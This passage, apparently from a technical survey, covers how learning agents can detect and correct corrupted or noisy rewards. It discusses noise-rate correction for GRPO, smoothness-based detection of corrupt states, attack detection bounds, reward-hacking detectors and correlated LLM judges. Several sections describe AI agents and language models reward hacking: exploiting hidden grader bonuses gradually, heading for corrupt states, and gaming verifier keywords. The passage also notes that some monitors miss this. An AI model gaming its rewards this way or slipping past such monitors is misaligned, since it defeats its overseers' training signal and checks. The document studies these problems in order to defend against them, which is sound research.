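On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, the method reached 73.77% accuracy, against 58.93% for ordinary training. Those errors were artificial. The program that produced them compared each image's features with randomly chosen directions, which largely guaranteed that similar images got similar error rates. On Clothing1M, a collection of a million photographs of clothes with about 38% of the labels wrong, accuracy rose less, from 68.94% to 73.34%.

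A robot could use the same idea to roughly estimate how reliable its feedback is in each state, if it measures similarity in a useful way. A dry spot beside the shower and a wet spot inside it may be half a metre apart, but the sensor fails only in the wet one. If the robot's description of a state included water on the sensor, it could tell the two spots apart. But it would still need some correct feedback from wet places to learn that the readings there are false.

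### Rewards with more than two values

When rewards can take several values, a *reward confusion matrix* replaces FP and FN. Each row lists the probabilities of the possible readings for one true reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) brought this approach to reinforcement learning and inverts the matrix to get the corrected rewards. For two values and the rates above, this again gives −0.286 and 1.143, and the determinant of the matrix is J.

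With three reward values, noise can put states in the wrong order even when its rates are constant. Suppose a sensor reads true rewards of 0.5 and 1 correctly but reports a true 0 as 1 in 60% of cases. States worth 0 then average 0.6 and rank above states worth 0.5. Inverting the matrix leaves readings of 0.5 and 1 unchanged and turns a reading of 0 into −1.5. The states worth 0 now average 0.4 × (−1.5) + 0.6 × 1 = 0, which correctly ranks them below the states worth 0.5.

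The agent still has to estimate the matrix of error rates. If it can return to the same state, it can treat the majority reading there as the true reward and count how often single readings differ from it. With an error rate of 0.2, the majority of five readings is wrong about 6% of the time, and the majority of 25 less than 0.1% of the time. This method works only if errors are independent between visits and the true value is the most common reading. In the corrupt reward MDP, a corrupt state gives the same false reading at every visit, so all the readings agree on the false value.

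*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2025) does not require a separately estimated matrix. It divides the range of rewards into intervals and assumes that noise moves a reward to another interval with probabilities that depend only on the true reward. A neural network, the *distributional reward critic*, learns how often each interval occurs for a given state, action and next state. The method then shifts each incoming reward into the interval to which the network assigns the highest probability. If the intervals are 0.2 wide and a true reward of 0.42 arrives as 0.82, the method moves it down two intervals and recovers 0.42.

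The network also learns from similar states, so the agent doesn't need to visit exactly the same state many times. Chen and colleagues gave larger errors more weight in training, because a network trained mostly on low rewards might otherwise treat a rare high one as noise.

A more general version handles noise whose interval width is unknown. It trains several critics, each with a different number of intervals, and compares their prediction errors. The errors rise with the number of intervals until that number matches the noise's, after which they no longer rise steadily. The method uses a vote among the critics to locate this point.

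In tests with noise of the assumed kind, the critic methods had the highest return, or came within 5% of it, in 44 of 48 settings, compared with 11 for the best competing method. This result depends on the true interval being the most common one. In the example with three reward values, worthless states show a reading of 1 more often than 0, so the critic would replace the correct readings with false ones. An agent can solve that case by matrix inversion only if it already knows the matrix.

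### Correcting the verdicts in language-model training

In GRPO, the training algorithm that scores each answer against the average of its group, the corrected reward at first makes no difference. Suppose a verifier gives four answers the rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the scores are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The corrected rewards are 1.143, 1.143, −0.286 and −0.286, with a mean of 0.429 and a standard deviation of 0.714. The scores are the same as before, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any change of scale.

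El Mansouri and colleagues avoid this problem in two ways. They can use Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division, so the scores become ±0.714 where uncorrected rewards would give ±0.5. Or they can divide by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation, which they get by subtracting the variance due to noise.

The error rates are estimated on a fifth of the training problems, which are set aside and have known answers. Half of the right answers are spoiled by changing numbers or adding bugs to code, and the error rates are how often the reward model accepts a spoiled answer or rejects a right one. Applying these rates to the remaining problems with Dr. GRPO gave the following accuracies. The first four rows are for school mathematics and the last two for programming.

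| Language model | Reward model | FP | FN | J | Accuracy uncorrected | Accuracy corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.460 | 72.61% | 74.88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.588 | 70.90% | 73.20% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.460 | 63.98% | 68.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B-RM | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.588 | 52.52% | 59.21% |
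| Qwen3-0.6B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.237 | 9.01% | 10.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | RM-Mistral-7B | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.237 | 8.55% | 8.68% |

All six comparisons favour the correction, though chance may account for some of the smaller gains. In a further test with standard GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept the usual division, and accuracy fell from 76.47% to 72.82%. They took this as a sign that correcting the rewards alone does harm. But their own cancellation argument implies that the two runs should make practically the same updates, so the difference of nearly four points is probably due to chance. The 6.7-point gain for Llama-3.2-1B is less likely to be due to chance.

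The error rates depend on the assumption that the reward model errs as often on spoiled answers as on the mistakes a language model makes in its own reasoning. If the reward model spots a number that someone has changed in an otherwise sound solution but misses the language model's own mistakes, as it may, the correction is not valid.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two corrections. The *backward correction* removes the bias from each reward, as the formula above does. The *forward correction* reweights the terms of the training update so that, on average, the update points in the same direction as it would with clean rewards. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate.

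FN alone is enough to set the weights. Each accepted answer gets the weight FN, and each rejected answer gets FN − 1. With an FN of 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. Right answers then get an average weight of 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.9) = 0, so training does not directly push them up or down. If FP is 0.2, wrong answers average 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.7, which is −J. If FP were 0.4, they would average −0.5. The false-positive rate changes how hard training pushes wrong answers down, but not the direction. Because the probabilities of all answers add up to one, making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely.

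To estimate the false-negative rate during training, Cai and colleagues have a small language model recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejected. According to Gupta and Joshi, it rechecks about 10% of them. Suppose the checker accepts 400 answers out of 1,000, and the small model rechecks 60 of the 600 rejected ones and finds six that are right. Then probably about 60 of the 600 rejected answers are right. If all 400 accepted answers are right, the false-negative rate is 60/460, or 13%. If a quarter of them are wrong, only 300 are right, and the rate is 60/360, or 17%.

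The estimate therefore relies on the small model's judgement and on the checker accepting few wrong answers. The second condition is realistic for rule-based checkers. Gupta and Joshi report that Cai and colleagues tested such a checker on 500 competition problems and found that it rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers.

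Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction, when the checker's false negatives depended on the format of the answer. This is encouraging because errors that depend on format violate the assumption of a constant error rate. With real verifiers, the gains over the rule-based reward were smaller, between 1.2 and 2.8 points.

Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable error, a false positive that the model can learn to produce at will. The forward correction would probably fail, because wrong answers with a keyword that the verifier always accepts would get a weight of 0.1 every time, while right answers average 0. Training would then favour the keyword over the right answer.

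## Finding corrupt states as anomalies

An agent can learn from a constant error rate how often its feedback is wrong, but not which states are corrupt. To find those states, it can look for rewards that don't fit those of nearby states. If one thermometer in a district reads 45 degrees and all the others read 20, the odd one is probably broken, because temperature doesn't change that fast over a few hundred metres. Mancuso and colleagues apply this reasoning to rewards, assuming that the true reward changes gradually from state to state while corrupt rewards stick out as spikes.

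### Spiky corruption

The method needs a *distance* d(x, y) between any two states, which sets the most that their true rewards may differ. When two observed rewards differ by more than the distance, the pair is a *violation*. Mancuso and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. At least one state is not corrupt.
2. The true rewards of any two states differ by no more than their distance: |Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y).
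3. Every corrupt state has more violations with non-corrupt states alone than any non-corrupt state has with all states together.

Besides counting violations, one can add up their sizes. The total for a state x is then the sum, over all other states y, of

max(0, |R̂(x) − R̂(y)| − d(x, y))

The published formula has "min" instead of "max", which must be a misprint. With "min", violations would add zero and pairs within the limit would add zero or less, so the total could never be positive.

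The detection algorithm has three steps:

1. Count each state's violations with all other states, and sort the states from most violations to fewest.
2. Take the next state on the list and count its violations again, ignoring states already marked as corrupt.
3. If it has none left, stop. Otherwise, mark it as corrupt and return to step 2.

Under the third assumption, all the corrupt states are at the top of the list. Each of them violates the limit with at least one non-corrupt state, so the algorithm marks them all. When it reaches the first non-corrupt state, only non-corrupt states remain for comparison. By the second assumption, these never violate the limit with each other, so the algorithm stops without marking any of them.

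Mancuso and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In the first, the agent starts in the bottom right cell and should reach the top left. The distance between two cells is the number of steps between them, and two corners give a false reward of 11:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 10 (goal) | 9 | 8 | 7 | 11 (true reward 6) |
| Row 2 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
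| Row 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Row 5 | 11 (true reward 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 (start) |

The top right corner has a reward of 11 and the cell to its left has a reward of 7. They are one step apart, so their rewards can differ by at most 1, but they differ by 4. The corner violates the limit with eight cells, by a total of 17. A non-corrupt cell can only violate the limit with the two false corners, so it has at most two violations. The algorithm therefore marks both corners and stops.

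A false reading of 8 in that corner would pass the comparison with the 7, but it would be too high for the 6 directly below. Both cells would then have one violation, so the count would not show which was false. A false reading of 7 would pass every comparison.

After marking a state as corrupt, the agent replaces its reward with the lowest value consistent with the rewards of the unmarked states. To find this value, it takes each unmarked state's reward, subtracts that state's distance from the corrupt state, and keeps the largest result. For the top right corner this is 7 − 1 = 6, which is the true reward. Mancuso and colleagues prove that learning from these replacements leads to an optimal policy if at least one optimal policy avoids the corrupt states.

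The version in the experiments looks for violations among the states the agent visits in a single episode, because an agent doesn't see the whole grid at once. For this to be reliable, the third assumption must hold within every possible episode, which is a much stronger condition.

| Agent | First grid: true reward | First grid: episodes needed | Second grid: true reward | Second grid: episodes needed |
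|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from observed rewards | 48 | 5,421 | 48 | 4,194 |
| Detects and replaces corrupt rewards | 64 | 57,000 | 64 | 94,380 |
| Learns from true rewards | 64 | 31,410 | 64 | 45,310 |

Without detection, the agent quickly learned to go straight to a corrupt corner, where it collected an observed reward of 73. With detection, it earned as much true reward as an agent that saw the true rewards, but needed about twice as many episodes. The second grid has two more corrupt cells, placed so that the best route must cross one. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but the method still worked. Both grids are easy cases for the method because they contain large, isolated spikes in reward.

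### Where the distance comes from

The designers have to supply the distance, because choosing it means stating how fast the true reward can change, and the agent can't learn that from rewards that may be false. The algorithm misses false rewards if the distance is too large and marks true ones as corrupt if it is too small. Mancuso and colleagues point out that rescaling the rewards also requires rescaling the distance.

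Even with a distance, smoothness alone doesn't rule out the mirror-image world, because the reversed rewards are just as smooth. The third assumption, that false rewards conflict with other readings, does rule it out, because in that world the 10 at the goal would be false but wouldn't conflict with any other reading. The agent has to take this assumption on trust.

The third assumption can also fail when corrupt states outnumber sound ones nearby. Suppose the robot's bathroom has one dry spot that correctly reads 0 and three wet spots that read 1, with a distance of 0.3 between any two spots. The dry spot has three violations and each wet spot has one. The algorithm marks the dry spot as corrupt, even though it has the only correct reading in the bathroom, and then stops because it finds no conflict among the wet spots.

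A program could learn a distance from examples. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) tried this in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, using records of AI agents working on computer tasks. They trained a small network to map each record to a point. Records ended up far apart if they differed in whether the agent had received a reward, whether it had earned the reward by an exploit, and whether someone had told it to cheat. A simple classifier then used these points to detect exploits, and it reached an AUC of 0.947 on new tasks. The AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random exploit higher than a random honest run, so guessing gives 0.5.

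But the network could learn this distance only because people had labelled which rewards came from exploits. It also relied heavily on what the agents had written about their own work. When Belenky and colleagues removed that text, the AUC fell to 0.621, and a network trained without it reached only 0.763.

### Honest jumps and false slopes

Many correct rewards change suddenly. A chess program receives no reward until it wins, and two answers to a mathematics question may differ in one digit when only one deserves a reward. Suppose a language model solves a hard problem once in sixteen attempts and gets zero reward for the other fifteen. If the distance treats the attempts as similar, the smoothness method would mark the correct answer's reward as corrupt and replace it with something close to what the wrong answers received. The learner would lose its most useful piece of feedback. The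 designers could allow a larger jump at that point, but then a false reward there would pass too.

The opposite problem is a false reward that rises gradually. Suppose six cells in a row each have a true reward of 6, but their readings are 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11. No pair violates the limit, even though the last reading is off by 5. A reading that passes the comparison with a correct one at distance d can be wrong by as much as 2d, because the observed rewards may differ by d in one direction and the true rewards by d in the other. States deep inside a corrupt region can therefore have larger undetected errors than states next to a correct reading.

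Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, also assume smooth rewards, but replace the assumption about spikes with a limit on the total corruption across all rounds. Their agent repeatedly chooses from a continuous range of options while an adversary alters some of the rewards. Its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, even if the agent doesn't know the limit. However, a permanently corrupt state will exceed any fixed limit if the agent keeps visiting it. For example, a shower sensor that is off by 1 at every visit adds 100 units of corruption in 100 visits.

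False rewards can also appear gradually. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied agents in 15 games and simulated tasks and found that reward hacking emerged gradually in 67% of cases, suddenly in 24% and intermittently in the rest. A detector that compares each day's rewards with the previous day's would detect little change in most of these cases.

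Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested detectors on training runs where they knew what had gone wrong. They had one language model grade another's answers and added a hidden bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In one run, the model being trained began exploiting the bonus so gradually that the estimated starting point ranged from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold.

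A monitor that judged samples from one training step at a time missed the exploitation in three of six runs, whether or not it had access to the reward scores. A program that compared early answers with late ones found it in all six and estimated the starting point with an average error of 20 steps. Wang and colleagues explain that a single answer can look normal, but comparing answers from different stages reveals the shortcut. The comparison requires answers from before the exploitation began.

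### How much clean experience detection requires

Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much uncorrupted experience an agent needs to detect an attack. Their agent controls a machine over a network. It first learns from correct feedback, and later an attacker may replace the reports about the machine's state with invented ones. The attacker does not falsify the reward itself. The agent is *model-free*, meaning it learns how valuable each action is without learning how the machine works.

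From the clean period, the agent has an estimate Q̂(x, u) of the total future reward after taking action u in state x. It also has V̂(x), the same estimate for the best action in x. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. If the agent then receives a reward r and a report that the new state is x′, it computes

deviation = Q̂(x, u) − r − γV̂(x′)

and averages this over many visits to the same state and action. With perfect estimates and honest reports, the average would approach zero. If the estimates are off by at most ε, the average can still reach (1 + γ)ε without any attack, so the agent raises the alarm only above that level.

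False reports shift the average, because the attacker's picture of the machine is not quite right. Rani and Franceschetti call the smallest such shift over all states and actions the *minimum value drift*, Φ. They use the smallest because the agent's policy may never visit the places where the shift is larger. The agent's own errors can cancel part of the shift, leaving an average of only Φ − (1 + γ)ε. The agent can be sure of detecting the attack without raising false alarms if this is still above the alarm level, which gives the condition

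Φ > 2(1 + γ)ε

With γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, the drift must exceed 0.28. If the attacker falsifies only half of the reports, the average shift is half as large, so the drift must exceed 0.56. The guarantee fails below these levels because the agent may be unable to tell false reports from its own errors. For example, it fails when the false reports lead to the same expected value as the true ones, since the drift is then zero.

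More clean learning restores the guarantee by making ε smaller. But an attacker who watches the machine for longer models it more accurately, which makes Φ smaller. Both shrink with the square root of the learning time, so the agent's clean learning time has to grow in proportion to the attacker's. That time also scales with (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³, which is about 9 for γ = 0.4 and 3,610 for γ = 0.9, so agents that plan far ahead need much more clean experience. In simulations with eleven states, the boundary between attacks that the agent mostly caught and those it mostly missed was a straight line, as the theory predicts.

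Rani and Franceschetti also state that no detection algorithm can do better than this proportional growth. But their proof assumes the condition they derived for their own detector, so it doesn't rule out a different detector that needs less clean experience.

The same calculation would apply to false rewards. If someone added 0.5 to every reward in the kitchen after the clean period, the average deviation there would shift by 0.5. But if the shower sensor was faulty from the first day, the robot has learned to expect a reward of 1 in the shower, so the deviation is zero. The result is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem because the agent needs outside knowledge that its early feedback was correct. It also has to keep its early estimates fixed, since an agent that kept learning would gradually come to expect the false rewards.

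### Detectors facing unfamiliar corruption

An anomaly detector should in principle catch kinds of corruption that nobody anticipated, but few researchers have tested this. Shihab and colleagues applied an *isolation forest* to ten statistics of each episode's rewards, such as the variance and the number of sudden changes. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest. About 72% of the episodes the detector flagged involved tampering, and it found 75% of the episodes that did.

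This was the weakest of Shihab and colleagues' six detectors. The strongest compared the observed rewards with the true ones, which an agent can't do. For testing, they held back some combinations of environment and learning algorithm but used the same kinds of tampering as in training.

*ADG* (2025) describes a method that looks for atypical steps in stored data and reconstructs them from the steps before and after. The tests covered random and adversarial corruption of rewards. In the random case, the false rewards came from a range 30 times as wide as the basic corruption scale, because learning from stored data tends to withstand small random errors. The wide range makes the false rewards easier to spot than a small but consistent bias.

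For large language models, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls classical anomaly detection "inherently insufficient", because the models' strategies no longer show up in simple measures such as how often a model visits a state. Newer detectors therefore analyze the content of the answers. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) proposes sampling 512 answers to the same question and checking whether they fall into two separate groups, with the biased group receiving higher rewards. This method identified the affected questions with an AUC of 0.74. It checks only for this known pattern, so it would miss a model that gave only biased answers, since those would not form two groups.

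The most direct test of unfamiliar corruption is *RH-Detect*, in which Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) gathered examples of reward hacking from eleven public datasets and asked language models to identify them from the transcripts. The best model reached an AUC of 0.962 without special training. It had more information than rewards alone provide, because it could compare the task instructions with what the agent did. The four strongest models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tool-use tasks than on the rest.

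Quan and colleagues then trained a small language model as a detector on five of the datasets and tested it on the sixth, repeating this so that each of the six was left out once. Training raised the AUC on five of the six, in one case from 0.745 to 0.984. On the other, a collection of short writing and programming tasks with gameable scoring rules, it lowered the AUC from 0.869 to 0.729. Detectors also failed to carry over between formats. One trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on new multiple-choice questions but 0.492 on transcripts, where the untrained model had scored 0.783.

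On average across the six datasets, training improved the detector's ranking of suspicious cases but made its probabilities worse. A standard measure that penalises confident mistakes rose from 0.550 to 1.373. An agent that used these probabilities as reliability estimates to weight its feedback would be most misled when the detector was confident and wrong.

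## Finding corruption by comparing independent sources

The detectors in the last section compared a state's reward with the rewards of other states, or with earlier experience that the designers knew to be sound. An agent could instead compare feedback on the same state from different sources. If two bathroom scales show different weights for the same person, at least one is wrong, and a third may show which. Comparing sources works even where rewards jump suddenly, but only if the sources don't all make the same mistakes.

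### One, two and three labels

*Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) begins with two explanations that a single label cannot distinguish. Suppose a robot bakes cakes and a taster approves 70% of them. Perhaps every cake is good and the taster wrongly rejects 30%. Or perhaps only 70% are good, and the taster rejects 10% of the good ones and approves 23.3% of the bad ones, which gives the same approval rate (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 = 0.7). The robot should ignore the rejections under the first explanation, but learn to bake better under the second.

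More tasters with the same error rates and independent mistakes can separate the explanations, much as the labels of neighbouring inputs did for Zhu and colleagues:

| Share of cakes that get unanimous approval | All cakes good, FN 0.3 | 70% good, FN 0.1, FP 0.233 |
|---|---|---|
| One taster | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Two tasters | 0.49 | 0.583 |
| Three tasters | 0.343 | 0.514 |

Two tasters are enough to distinguish these two cases, but an earlier version of Liu (2022) gives an example where they are not. In one case, 70% of the cakes are good and both error rates are 0.2. In the other, 80% are good, with an FN of 0.242 and an FP of 0.07. In both cases, each taster would approve 62% of the cakes, and two tasters would both approve 46% and both reject 22%. Adding a third taster distinguishes the cases, because all three would approve 36.1% of the cakes in the first and 34.8% in the second.

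Liu and colleagues prove that three labels per input are, in general, necessary and sufficient to identify the labels' error rates. The labels must be informative, and independent of one another given the true label. If all three labels belong to the same input rather than to neighbouring inputs, the error rates can differ for every input, and the agent needs no anchor points.

### Kruskal's condition

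The proof uses a theorem that Kruskal published in 1977. Write the error rates of each source as a matrix with one row for each true label, containing the probabilities of the labels that the source may report. The *Kruskal rank* of the matrix is the largest number r such that any r of its rows are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. With K possible labels and n sources, the data determine all the error rates, apart from the naming of the labels, if

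Kr₁ + Kr₂ + … + Krₙ ≥ 2K + n − 1

For good and bad cakes, K is 2 and the rows are (1 − FP, FP) and (FN, 1 − FN). The rank is 2 unless the rows are identical, which happens only when J is zero, meaning that the taster's verdict doesn't depend on whether the cake is good. The ranks of three informative tasters add up to 6, exactly the number required. If one of them approves cakes at random, the total falls to 5 and identification is no longer guaranteed. With two tasters, the total is at most 4, and the condition requires 5. Failing the condition doesn't prove that identification is impossible, so Liu needed a separate example for two labels.

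A simple calculation shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. For two tasters A and B, take the share of cakes that both approve and subtract the share that both would approve if their verdicts were unrelated. This is the covariance of their verdicts, and for independent mistakes it equals p(1 − p)J_A J_B, where p is the share of good cakes. Suppose the covariances are 0.12 for A and B, 0.08 for A and C, and 0.06 for B and C. Then

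p(1 − p)J_A² = 0.12 × 0.08 / 0.06 = 0.16

If half the cakes are good, J_A is 0.8, and the same method gives 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. Taster A agrees with each of the others more than they agree with each other, so A is the most accurate. We don't need to know the share of good cakes in advance, because how often all three approve provides the missing equation.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced this way of rating observers for medical records, where clinicians may record different answers for the same patient and nobody knows the true one. Their algorithm estimates the probability of each possible true answer from the observers' reports, giving more weight to observers it currently rates as accurate. It then re-estimates each observer's error rates as if those probabilities were correct, and repeats both steps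 until the estimates settle, a procedure Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

The guarantee gets weaker as the number of possible labels grows. Three labels per input suffice only if all K rows of the matrix are linearly independent, which Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023) point out in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* is harder to ensure with many classes. Without that assumption, they show that each input needs 2K − 1 labels. That is still three when the only classes are good and bad, but 19 for ten classes and 1,999 for an image collection with a thousand. Because collecting so many labels would be too expensive, they generate the extra ones from each image's nearest neighbours. Liu and colleagues warn that artificial labels are likely to become dependent on one another.

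### When the truth never varies

Kruskal's theorem also requires every true label to occur with some probability. This holds for a cake on the table, which is sometimes good and sometimes bad, but not in the corrupt reward MDP, where each state has a single fixed true reward. Suppose several independent sensors monitor the shower and each reads 1 on 70% of visits. Showering may be good, with each sensor missing it 30% of the time, or bad, with each sensor giving a false reading 70% of the time. The probability that all k sensors read 1 is 0.7^k under both explanations, however large k is. Assuming that the sensors are better than chance doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a sensor with a false positive rate of 0.7 and a false negative rate of 0.1 still reads 1 more often in good states than in bad ones.

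The robot can get the variation it needs by comparing the sensors across many rooms. But it then has to assume that each sensor has the same error rates in all those rooms, or at least within groups of similar ones. So when the true reward is fixed, using independent sources relaxes the assumption of constant error rates less than it first seems to from the theorem.

Within such a group, the features of a state can replace extra labels. The robot might have one taster's verdict, the colour of the crust and the weight of the cake. If the features are independent of one another given the quality, each provides separate evidence about it. Liu and colleagues prove that one noisy label is then enough if there are at least K informative features. They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 photographs using Zhu and colleagues' estimator. With 30% of the labels wrong, the estimated error rates were off by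 14.5 percentage points on average when the features came from a network trained on the noisy labels. Using features from networks trained without the labels reduced this to 4.4 points, and to 3.7 when the training was designed to keep the features separate.

### Which label is which

Even unlimited data from three perfectly independent tasters cannot rule out the mirror-image house. Swapping good and bad everywhere flips the sign of every taster's J, but each covariance contains the product of two Js, so it stays the same. With K labels, the same ambiguity applies to all K! ways of renaming them.

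Medical statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests for a disease. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) solve it in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* by requiring every test to be positive at least as often in sick people as in healthy ones, which means J cannot be negative. An agent would need to know this about only one source, because the covariances show which sources tend to agree with it and which tend to contradict it.

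### Feedback received somewhere else

The robot's own sensor is an unreliable source of information about the shower, because it is wet whenever the robot is there. Everitt and colleagues therefore extended their model with *decoupled feedback*, which the agent can receive about one state while it is in another. At each step, the agent gets a reading about a randomly chosen state, or a blank if its current state gives no information about the chosen one. A state now counts as corrupt if the readings the agent receives there may be false, whichever state they describe.

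Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, A and B, whose rewards can only be 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one of the states is corrupt:

| Type of feedback | Readings received in A | Readings received in B | True rewards still possible (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | A is 0 | B is 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | A is 0, B is 1 | A is 0, B is 1 | (0, 1) |

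Either reading could be false with ordinary feedback, but with decoupled feedback, any explanation other than (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, which the agent can rule out. The two positions happened to agree here, but if they had disagreed, the agent could not have determined which was right.

The general theorem also covers sources that disagree. Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states. Among 2q + 1 readings, at most q are false, so at least q + 1 are correct, and these all agree, so the majority is right. For example, if at most one room in the house is corrupt, the robot can learn the true reward for showering from readings in three rooms.

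Once the robot knows that showering is worth 0, it can tell that the reading of 1 in the shower is false. This gives it the reliability estimate that rewards alone couldn't provide. Everitt and colleagues note that slightly weaker conditions would be enough if the agent excluded each corrupt state as it found it and then reconsidered the remaining readings.

The theorem shows that learning takes a finite time, but the bound is very large. With |S| states, |A| actions and an expected D steps between the two most distant states, it is 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps. For ten rooms, four actions and a D of 3, that comes to about 49 million steps. The proof assumes the agent explores at random, so sensible exploration should be much faster. In the long run, the CR agent's average regret falls to zero, whereas with ordinary feedback two corrupt states could keep it close to the maximum.

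Unlike Kruskal's theorem, this result doesn't require independent errors. An attacker could choose the q corrupt states and coordinate everything the agent receives there, and the majority would still be right. But the agent needs a reliable limit on how many states can be corrupt, which is a strong assumption. If all the rooms share one network cable, for example, a single fault may corrupt every room at once.

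### Demonstrations, stories and human evaluations

Everitt and colleagues use the theorem to compare four ways of teaching an agent what people want. One is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, in which the agent infers the true reward from the actions of a person who knows it.

| Source | What the agent can learn about | Does it meet the theorem's condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | The state it is in | Only if no state is corrupt |
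| Human demonstrations | States that it could soon reach from its position | Often not, because few positions give information about each state |
| Stories | Any state that someone can describe | Yes, if it can hear stories in enough places |
| Occasional careful evaluations by people | Any state, including while the agent is back in the laboratory | Yes, if the laboratory is safe |

Some researchers had argued that an agent learning from demonstrations would be immune to corruption, since it treats what it sees only as evidence and has no incentive to falsify it. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample with two rooms. In one room, the agent's camera always shows the person trying to stay, but half the time the person ends up in the other room. The person may want to stay and succeed only half the time, or may be trying to leave and succeed half the time while the camera misreports the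 attempts. Both explanations predict the same observations, and the person's actions in the other room have no effect that could show which is correct. If the camera is in fact faulty, an agent that considers this explanation less likely will stay in the wrong room forever. This example is more contrived than the shower example, so Everitt and colleagues think such agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

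They expect agents that combine several sources to be the safest, and they compare this with how people learn values from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should be showering.

The theorem covers errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the feedback. If the person in the kitchen is mistaken about showers, the mistake will be the same in every room where the robot asks, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational demonstrations and mistaken evaluations need different assumptions. A version of the no-free-lunch theorem still applies if nothing limits the corruption.

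### How many votes does a panel have?

Reading the shower sensor three times gives three labels but no new information, because its errors are completely dependent. Partial dependence is more common. If the errors of k sources have an average correlation of ρ, the average of their errors varies as much as it would with only

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With a ρ of 0 this is k, and with a ρ of 1 it is 1. However many sources one adds, the number stays below 1/ρ.

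Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to language models that judge text. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The majority verdict of 100 human annotators counted as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes.

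All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% under independence. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

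Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so the majority answer among annotators may not always be a good standard. But the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 1.99 on a different task with definite right answers. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much either, and the three most strongly correlated pairs of models were all from different companies. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would provide between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same kinds of task.

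Dawid and Skene's method, which tries to work out which judges to trust, did slightly worse than a simple majority on the sentence pairs, with 70.7%. It did a little better than the majority on one of the other three datasets, but closed only a tenth of the gap to independent voting. A method that learns reliability from agreement will overrate judges who make the same mistakes.

More accurate models do not have more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared newer models with small open-weight ones, whose parameters are public, on 400 pairs of answers where one answer was known to be better:

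| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
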